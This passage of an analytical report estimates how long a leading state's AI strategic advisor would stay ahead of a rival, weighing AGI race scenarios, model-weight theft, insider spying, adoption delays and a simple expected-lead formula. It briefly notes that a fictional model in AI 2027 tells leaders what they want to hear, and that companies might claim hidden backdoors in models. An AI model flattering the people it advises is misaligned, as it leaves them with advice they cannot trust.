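Professional Go players seem to have learned this way after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program and 58 billion simulated game patterns to estimate how good each move was, comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after other possible moves.

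According to Scientific American, the quality of human Go play stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also found that players made more previously unrecorded moves. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average been worse than familiar ones, but afterwards they became associated with better play. Players still did not improve enough to beat the best programs consistently.

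The timing doesn't prove that the programs caused all of this, and a rival state would have much less to learn from. Go players could replay every move of AlphaGo's published games, and within a couple of years they could also run strong programs on their own computers and use them to test other moves. A rival watching the lead state sees a few dozen decisions, often only the public part of each, and can't question the advisor. If the players learned mainly by questioning the programs, their progress is better evidence about a rival that has bought or copied a model than about one that can only watch.

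Some lessons are simple enough to learn by watching. Suppose the lead state's advisor recommends a private threat with a face-saving concession, and this works in two crises. The rival was the target both times, so it knows exactly what the lead state offered. It can try the same approach on its own neighbours. In the third crisis, it may also ignore the threat and wait for the concession. The lead state would then need a new strategy from its advisor, even though the rival was never close to copying the model.

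## What do published AGI race scenarios assume about the lead?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. Since 2024 several writers have published scenarios in which the United States and China race to build it. Some are stories with dated events and others are arguments about strategy, but nearly all make assumptions about how far ahead the United States is and whether it can stay there. They focus mainly on AI that speeds up AI research and so helps build its own successor, which is a different job from advising a government on strategy. But such an AI would probably make a strong advisor too, and a rival could get it through the same channels as an AI built to give strategic advice.

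The works described here all come from the United States and treat it as the lead state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that rivals would sabotage any project that threatened to leave them far behind. *AI 2027*, published that April, is a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four others, including the blogger Scott Alexander. One of the four explains the story's account of theft in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes one future in which Washington tightens its controls on China and another in which it doesn't.

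| Scenario | American lead | Does China steal the weights? | Effect of theft on the lead | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Years, if American companies keep their techniques secret | It could, and the worst time would be just before AI automates AI research | The lead vanishes | The thief can automate its own research immediately |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No figure, but rivals wouldn't accept a large lead | It probably could | No estimate | Data centres are easy to sabotage and hard to protect from a superpower |
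| AI 2027 | About six months until early 2027 | Yes, in February 2027 | Two months by August 2027 | The stolen model speeds up Chinese research, but China has fewer chips |
| Anthropic, tighter controls | 12–24 months in 2028 | Not considered | — | China lacks chips and can't copy American models' answers |
| Anthropic, no tighter controls | A few months in 2028 | Not considered | — | China smuggles and rents chips, and distils American models |

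### The theft in AI 2027

In the story, the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the best models of its American rival, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. Chinese spies regularly steal OpenBrain's techniques, but China's leaders hesitate to steal the model weights because they expect OpenBrain to notice and shut them out. If they take the current model, Agent-1, they may miss a better one, but if they wait, OpenBrain's security may become too strong. Axelrod studied the same timing problem for spies and broken codes.

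In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 in January 2027 and decides not to release it, so a rival can neither buy it nor train on its answers. In February, China uses an insider's access to copy Agent-2 in pieces from many servers in under two hours. A monitoring system raises the alarm that morning, too late to stop the theft. Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. Its spies take American techniques, but Russia can't do much with them because it has no serious AI project.

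By August DeepCent is two months behind. It is improving its AI at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips, and AI 2027 predicts that the gap will grow again. In the earlier example with models A and B, a single theft left the rival as far behind as before once the lead state moved on to B. In AI 2027, China keeps some of its gain because Agent-2 can do AI research. It triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, and it gives DeepCent similar help. A stolen model that gave excellent advice on sanctions but couldn't help train its successor would bring no such lasting gain.

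The story has less detail about how long governments take to use what they have. In late 2026 the Pentagon is buying more from OpenBrain, but bureaucracy slows its efforts to connect what it buys to military systems. In mid-2027 OpenBrain's managers begin taking strategic advice from Agent-3, the next model, and trust it more as its short-term advice proves right. It is less helpful with decisions whose results are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear, which would be a serious fault in an advisor to a head of government. Anthropic assumes much faster use, writing that a regime could field a new military capability within weeks. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT were much slower, since the model they built it on was already about a year old.

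### File size and limits on outgoing data

Dean adapts RAND's security levels by adding a deadline. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. He expects the largest models to reach 10 terabytes in April 2027, at one byte per weight. A thief would then have to copy 5 terabytes a month, or about 15 megabits a second continuously. Dean therefore sees restricting the fast connections out of data centres as the main step towards security level 3 (SL3), and expects American companies to do this in 2026.

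After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its remaining fast connections. It calculates that copying Agent-3, also about 10 terabytes, would now take more than three months, and that American intelligence would probably detect an operation that large in advance.

These limits are only as accurate as the estimate of the file's size. In the story itself, Agent-2's file is about 3 terabytes, far smaller than Dean's figure for that spring. A thief could copy it in about 18 days at 15 megabits a second. Real files can also take up less than one byte per weight, and Kimi K3's take up little more than half a byte per weight.

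A researcher who commented on a draft of the story later came to doubt the limits for similar reasons. Developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves could probably compress a model further than the story allows, for example by distilling it before sending it out. The researcher's best guess was that China would steal the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights of one of them. The researcher considered a single theft plausible but less likely.

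The value of stealing only the later training depends on where a model's ability comes from. The thief still needs the large file if most of the ability comes from the first, very expensive stage of training, but a much smaller stolen model might keep most of the value if the ability comes mostly from reinforcement learning. The commenter thought either was possible. Repeated theft would matter more for an advisory lead than the single theft in the story, because it could keep the rolling lag short.

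### Insiders, detection and the workshop polls

An employee can also carry techniques out in his head. Dean counts a month's secrets as lost if 1 of the 10 most valuable kilobytes leaks, roughly one paragraph out of ten. No limit on outgoing data could catch a leak that small. Dean says it is about a million times less data than a thief of the weights would need each month, but by his own figures (1 kilobyte against 2 terabytes) it is two billion times less.

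He assumes that in December 2024 the leading American company had 1,000 employees with broad access to its secrets, and that five of them were helping China. He based this 0.5% rate roughly on the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. By the end of 2026, he assumes there are 20 spies among 2,000 employees. After the theft, the company cuts off most of its staff's access, and in August 2027 one spy remains among 200 people.

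Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about keeping techniques secret. In Situational Awareness, he guesses that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet and watch them closely. He points to trading firms that keep their secrets even though an employee could ruin them by talking to a competitor for an hour. But a trading firm's competitors can't threaten an employee's family or spend a billion dollars on one operation, as a state can.

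Dean drew some of his numbers from two polls of people at AI security workshops run by FAR.Labs. The first had 27 answers and the second about ten.

| Statement | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030 | November 2024 | 78% agreed |
| No company will reach SL5 without legal pressure and government help | November 2024 | 63% agreed |
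| With over $100 billion, the US government could bring a whole frontier developer to SL5 in under six months | November 2024 | 22% agreed, 56% disagreed |
| 200 top researchers on an American government project would include a spy or someone under coercion | January 2025 | 51% chance |
| The same for a Chinese project | January 2025 | 32% chance |
| The US government would discover a theft in 2027 within a month | January 2025 | 47% chance |
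| The Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, will reach SL5 before 2028 | January 2025 | 42% chance |

The 78% is the share of people who agreed, not the probability of theft. People who go to AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most. Dean then raised the last two figures, arguing that faster AI progress would make the government pay closer attention. He has the government discover the theft within a month, whereas in the story it finds out the same day.

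The unadjusted 47% is more worrying for the lead state because it means its leaders would probably still believe they were ahead for at least a month after losing the lead.

The lead state could also try to regain its lead by sabotage. In Dean's scenario, American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese AI research by 40% by December 2027. Sabotage like this would take a large advantage in hacking. Participants in the second workshop thought that American AI would have to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as those Chinese AI could handle for sabotage to add even one month to the lead within three months.

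### Why the other scenarios expect something else

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default. They had stopped publishing their best techniques, and he thought the secrets they would discover before AGI could be equivalent to a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. But he expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. He thought a thief could do little with GPT-4's weights, but he feared that China would steal a model able to automate AI research just as such automation became possible. A security specialist told him that China could probably steal such a model if it made this its top priority, even if the companies ran a crash security programme, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

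Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a large lead could last long enough for theft to matter. They compare the situation to nuclear deterrence. A state that feared a rival's AI project could spy on it, secretly damage its training runs, attack its power supply and finally bomb the data centre. They call protection against a superpower's spies "implausible", because it would take years and drive away the Chinese citizens who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They would protect model weights from terrorists instead. They also suggest that a company could claim, truthfully or not, to have hidden backdoors in its models. A rival that stole such a model might then test it for months before letting its leaders rely on it.

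The argument about sabotage applies less well to an AI advisor. Sabotage works best against the huge data centres that train new models, while a cabinet's advisor might need fewer than 200 chips in an ordinary building. A rival might also not see better forecasts as a bid for world domination. If the rival did attack, the lead state would keep its present advisor but lose time on the next one.

Anthropic's scenario bases its 12-to-24-month American lead on chips. It cites a study that estimates the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if Washington tightens its restrictions. In this scenario, China would not match America's best 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't show how 11 times the computing power would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also leaves out the theft of model weights, which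 could end the lead in any one model within weeks.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because the measures it asks for would slow its Chinese competitors. Other authors had interests too. Wang ran Scale AI, a defence contractor, when he co-wrote a paper that urges armies to adopt AI. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't sell models, though a forecast of imminent danger brings attention to their non-profit.

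### How the assumptions look in 2026

The six-month lead that AI 2027 assumes is consistent with the lags measured in 2026, most of which fall between three and ten months.

*AI 2027* was less accurate about the gaps between American companies. In the scenario, the others are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, puts the real lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. This makes theft easier than in the scenario, because a spy who can't get into the best company can steal a model from the second or third and lose at most about two months. The lead state's security is therefore roughly that of its least protected leading developer.

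China hasn't clearly followed the scenario either. AI 2027 predicts that Beijing will start merging its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, but CNAS was still describing fierce competition between them that June. The scenario dates the theft to February 2027, so that prediction can't be checked yet. The forecasts behind the scenario for when AI will automate coding have also moved later, which would give companies more time to improve security before the most valuable models exist.

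The lead of years that Aschenbrenner forecast hasn't appeared. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one is that open models would fade because secrecy would leave them far behind. The best open models are within months of the frontier. He could reply that his forecast of a long lead depended on American companies keeping their secrets, and that they didn't. But Chinese developers may have found many of the same techniques themselves, and the length of the gap alone can't show whether they did or whether the techniques leaked.

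The US government has since done part of what Anthropic asked. Its November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, one of the loopholes Anthropic wanted closed. The Chinese lag could grow to nine months, according to the projection in Tom's Hardware, but that would still be less than twelve.

### Why stated leads differ

In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was perhaps three to six months behind the US (Alper 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). A year later, after leaving the post, he said six to nine months (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Both times he was arguing against heavy regulation, and a short lead strengthens that argument. Experts told PolitiFact in January 2026 that China was just months behind, and Anthropic said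 "at least several months" in May. In June Axios cited Stanford's AI Index Report as suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality.

Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates compare different models. Most published estimates of the lag count from when an American model goes on sale, but AI 2027 counts from OpenBrain's internal models, which makes the lead longer. Counting China's unreleased models as well could shorten it again. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that China had very good unreleased models.

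Other estimates measure the lead in chips. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that, after Sacks gave his estimate of three to six months, the White House explained that he had meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Sacks himself put Nvidia a year and a half or two years ahead of Huawei that month, in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025). The gap in chips is a better guide to how soon a rival can train a better model than to the advice its leaders can get now.

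A lead can also shrink in months while it grows in research progress. In the scenario AI 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's work on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would be without AI, so China's six-month lag equals nine months of ordinary progress. The speedup reaches 10 times in June 2027 and 25 times in August, so the two months between DeepCent and OpenBrain equal between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. China is then four months closer by the calendar but at least twice as far behind in algorithms. If AI speeds up research that much, a rival two months behind could get much worse advice from its AI than one that was six months behind a year earlier.

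## How long would the lead last with every channel open?

A rival can pursue several channels at once, such as waiting for an open model while its spies try to steal the original. The fixed-level lead ends when the rival has obtained the model through the fastest channel and absorbed it. The estimate below is this report's own, and several of its inputs are guesses, so it is mainly useful for showing how much each input matters.

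### A year without theft

Suppose the lead state has a secret advisor six months ahead of any public model, and open models match public ones after another six months. A rival that insists on its own copy then waits 12 months. This estimate doesn't count distillation and the rival's own development separately, because the best open models already benefit from both. If both states take three months to put a model into use, the lead is still 12 months.

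Theft could end the lead sooner. If the risk is the same every month and adds up to a 50% chance over a year, the monthly theft rate h is 0.0578, because e^(−12h) = 0.5. The chance that nobody has stolen the model after t months is e^(−ht). Adding up those chances over the D months that the lead would otherwise last gives:

expected lead = (1 − e^(−hD)) / h

With D = 12, that is 0.5 / 0.0578, or about 8.7 months. With a 10% yearly chance of theft, it is 11.4 months. Nobody seems to have published a yearly probability of theft, so both percentages are assumptions.

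The lead lasts 8.7 months on average, but almost no case is close to that average. In half the cases, nobody steals the model and the lead lasts the full year. In the other half, someone steals it and the lead lasts 5.3 months on average, and the leading state may not find out that its lead has ended.

### Three kinds of advisor

The same formula covers a model on general sale, a commercial model that only approved partners can use at first, and a secret state system trained on classified data. For the restricted model, the table assumes 3.5 months before general sale, about as long as the 105 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its sale of a similar model. All figures are in months.

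| Advisor | Rival willing to buy access | Own copy, no theft | Own copy, 10% yearly chance of theft | Own copy, 50% yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On general sale | About 0 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Restricted at first | 3.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Secret state system | 6 | 12 | 11.4 | 8.7 |

A rival's willingness to buy makes a difference of six months in every row, but only for questions it doesn't mind the seller seeing.

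The lead state could keep a secret system on an isolated network, which might justify the 10% figure. Its lead would then last about four months longer than with a restricted commercial model at 50%. Training the system further on intelligence files could extend the lead slightly, because a rival that downloads an equally good general model would still have to do similar training.

But six months is a generous estimate of the head start over public models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff got it, and OpenAI may have been about as quick with GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from about $150 in July to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the staff had just got the model OpenAI released in September as Astra. If the head start is only six weeks, the secret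 system's lead falls to 6 months with a 50% chance of theft, or 7.2 months with a 10% chance.

### How long it takes to put a model to use

If Willison is right, OpenAI's researchers integrated a new model into their work within weeks. But they are experts using their own company's software, and they had no secret archives to connect to it.

China's army was also quick to use AI for simple tasks. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a newspaper report from 23 March 2025 that the army had begun using DeepSeek's latest models in non-combat roles, about two months after the company released R1. The state arms maker Norinco had shown off a DeepSeek-powered vehicle in February, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. Using a model for command takes longer. In October, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*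 (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified purchases of DeepSeek-based systems in military procurement documents, but Chinese military experts were still only envisioning DeepSeek's use across the whole chain of command and intelligence. ChatBIT's builders were slower still, starting from a model about a year old.

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, has set ambitious targets for adopting AI. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that a January 2026 memo requires AI suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". The memo (Department of War, 2026) also gives the department's leading AI projects six months to give users a first demonstration. The agreements to run eight companies' AI on classified networks came in May, four months after the memo. In June the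 president signed a directive that again called for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

Preparing the data may take longer than preparing the model. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained in remarks published by Air University that too much of the department's data was "stranded" in separate programs and databases. He gave its branches 30 days to list the data they held, which is only the first step towards letting an AI advisor search it.

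Having access to AI doesn't guarantee better work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. None of this evidence measures how long a cabinet takes to rely on an AI advisor, but two months for routine staff work and up to a year for important decisions seems reasonable.

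### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from the secret system with a 50% yearly chance of theft, which gives a lead of 8.7 months, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Lead with a lower value | Lead with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for open models to match public ones | 6 months | 7.0 (3 months) | 10.4 (10 months) |
| Head start over public models | 6 months | 6.0 (6 weeks) | 11.2 (12 months) |
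| Yearly chance of theft | 50% | 11.4 (10%) | 4.7 (90%) |
| Rival's absorption time | 3 months | 6.7 (1 month) | 17.7 (12 months) |
| Lead state's absorption time | 3 months | 10.7 (1 month) | −0.3 (12 months) |

The length of the lead depends most on how quickly each state puts the model into use. A month's delay by the rival lengthens the lead by a month, and a month's delay by the lead state shortens it by the same amount. If the lead state needed a year to put its own model into use, the rival would on average start using the model about ten days before it. Delaying the open models by a month lengthens the lead by only about half a month, because there is an even chance that theft will already have ended it.

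Once a government has connected its files and trained its staff, it should be able to replace one model with the next much faster than it absorbed the first, and the Pentagon's memo requires systems that allow this. For later models, the chance of theft and the delay before release would then matter more than absorption time.

### When one channel affects another

The formula unrealistically treats theft as unrelated to the other channels. Withholding models from sale also weakens distillation, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. If the lead state's companies withheld a whole generation of models, and open models then needed eight months to catch up instead of six, the expected lead would grow from 8.7 to 9.6 months.

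Success in one channel can also speed up the others. Toner told the Senate that a thief can modify a stolen model and build on it. Spies who reach the weights may also find the developer's techniques on the same network.

Most theft attempts would come early, when success would shorten the lead the most, because a rival that expects an equally good open model next month has little reason to risk a theft. A crisis would also give the rival a reason to try every channel at once, just when the lead state most needs to be ahead.

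The lead state also can't be sure how good its security is. Suppose it is equally likely to face a 10% or a 90% yearly chance of theft. The average chance is still 50%, but the expected lead falls from 8.7 months to 8.0. If its security is poor, rivals will probably steal its next model too.

### The rolling lag after a theft

As with models A and B, a single theft closes the rolling lag only temporarily. If a rival that is normally 12 months behind steals the newest model and starts using it immediately, the lag grows from zero back to 12 months over the next year, averaging six months.

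If thefts keep happening at random, and each one takes the newest model, the formula for the expected lead also gives the rival's average lag over many years. At a 50% yearly chance of theft, that lag would be 8.7 months.

Copying techniques closes the gap more slowly than copying weights. Epoch AI notes that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's new method would need a training run of perhaps three months to use it, and the competitor would keep advancing in the meantime. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

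The lead state also has to keep replacing its own advisor. The top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A government that takes three months to adopt each model would usually be relying on one that had already lost first place. This matters less if the new leader is only slightly better.

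### Do the same months now mean a larger gap?

A 12-month lag now means more progress than it used to. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the gap between a leader and a rival 12 months behind is about the same as the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

AI that helps with AI research could widen the gap further. Epoch AI argues that the companies with the most chips can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, so their lead in ability could grow even if their lead in chips didn't. In April 2026 it thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

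Cunningham and colleagues try to work out when such progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Better models make research more productive, research makes training more efficient, and efficient training produces better models. Their rough calculation has three parts:

1. Research effort and training efficiency have both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort seems to bring about 1% more efficiency.
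2. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5) to produce another whole point.

They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero in early 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points gives roughly a fourfold increase. On these numbers, each point of progress leads to about 0.6 of another, so the effect fades. The researchers think the engineers' estimate is very probably too high, but that the benefit per point is rising.

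Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that this calculation is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. A government might not notice one starting. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can become self-amplifying before any speed-up is visible, and progress can also be fast without self-amplification.

One experiment suggests that AI still struggles to improve work that experts have already refined. METR gave six models up to $10,000 of computing each to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and the AI agents made only small improvements, as The Decoder reports.

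If the acceleration does come, Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power between states. But they expect the acceleration first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, with slower progress in "messier domains". Strategy is one of the messiest, so a rival could fall far behind on the index without getting much worse strategic advice than the leader.

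### Is there a ceiling on good advice?

Some events may be unpredictable for any advisor. Suppose the rival in the border crisis really has a 35% chance of withdrawing after a private threat. Over many such crises, an advisor that always forecasts 35% would average a Brier score of 0.228, and one that always forecasts 45% would average 0.238 (lower is better). The perfect forecast scores only slightly better because most of the score comes from uncertainty that neither advisor can remove. If both advisors also rate a private threat as the best option, the two governments would make the same choice.

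But part of what looks like chance may be evidence that nobody has understood. A better advisor might notice a pattern in how the rival's leader treats his generals, and use it to sort these crises into 40% where withdrawal is 80% likely and 60% where it is 5% likely. The overall chance is still 35%, but the average score improves from 0.228 to 0.093. The lead state would also know not to make the threat in the crises where the rival is unlikely to withdraw.

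Nobody knows how close current systems are to the ceiling on forecasting. The best systems and the best human forecasters score within a few points of each other on ForecastBench, which could mean that they are all near the ceiling or that deeper analysis doesn't improve scores on those questions. Even with a ceiling on forecasting, a better advisor could still think of an offer that neither government had considered.

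If the quality of strategic advice has a low ceiling, the fixed-level lead matters more than the rolling lag, and a secret advisor that had reached the ceiling would keep the lead state ahead for perhaps 9 to 12 months. If the ceiling is high or doesn't exist, a rival that stays 12 months behind would keep getting worse advice than the lead state, and the gap in quality would grow if research sped up.
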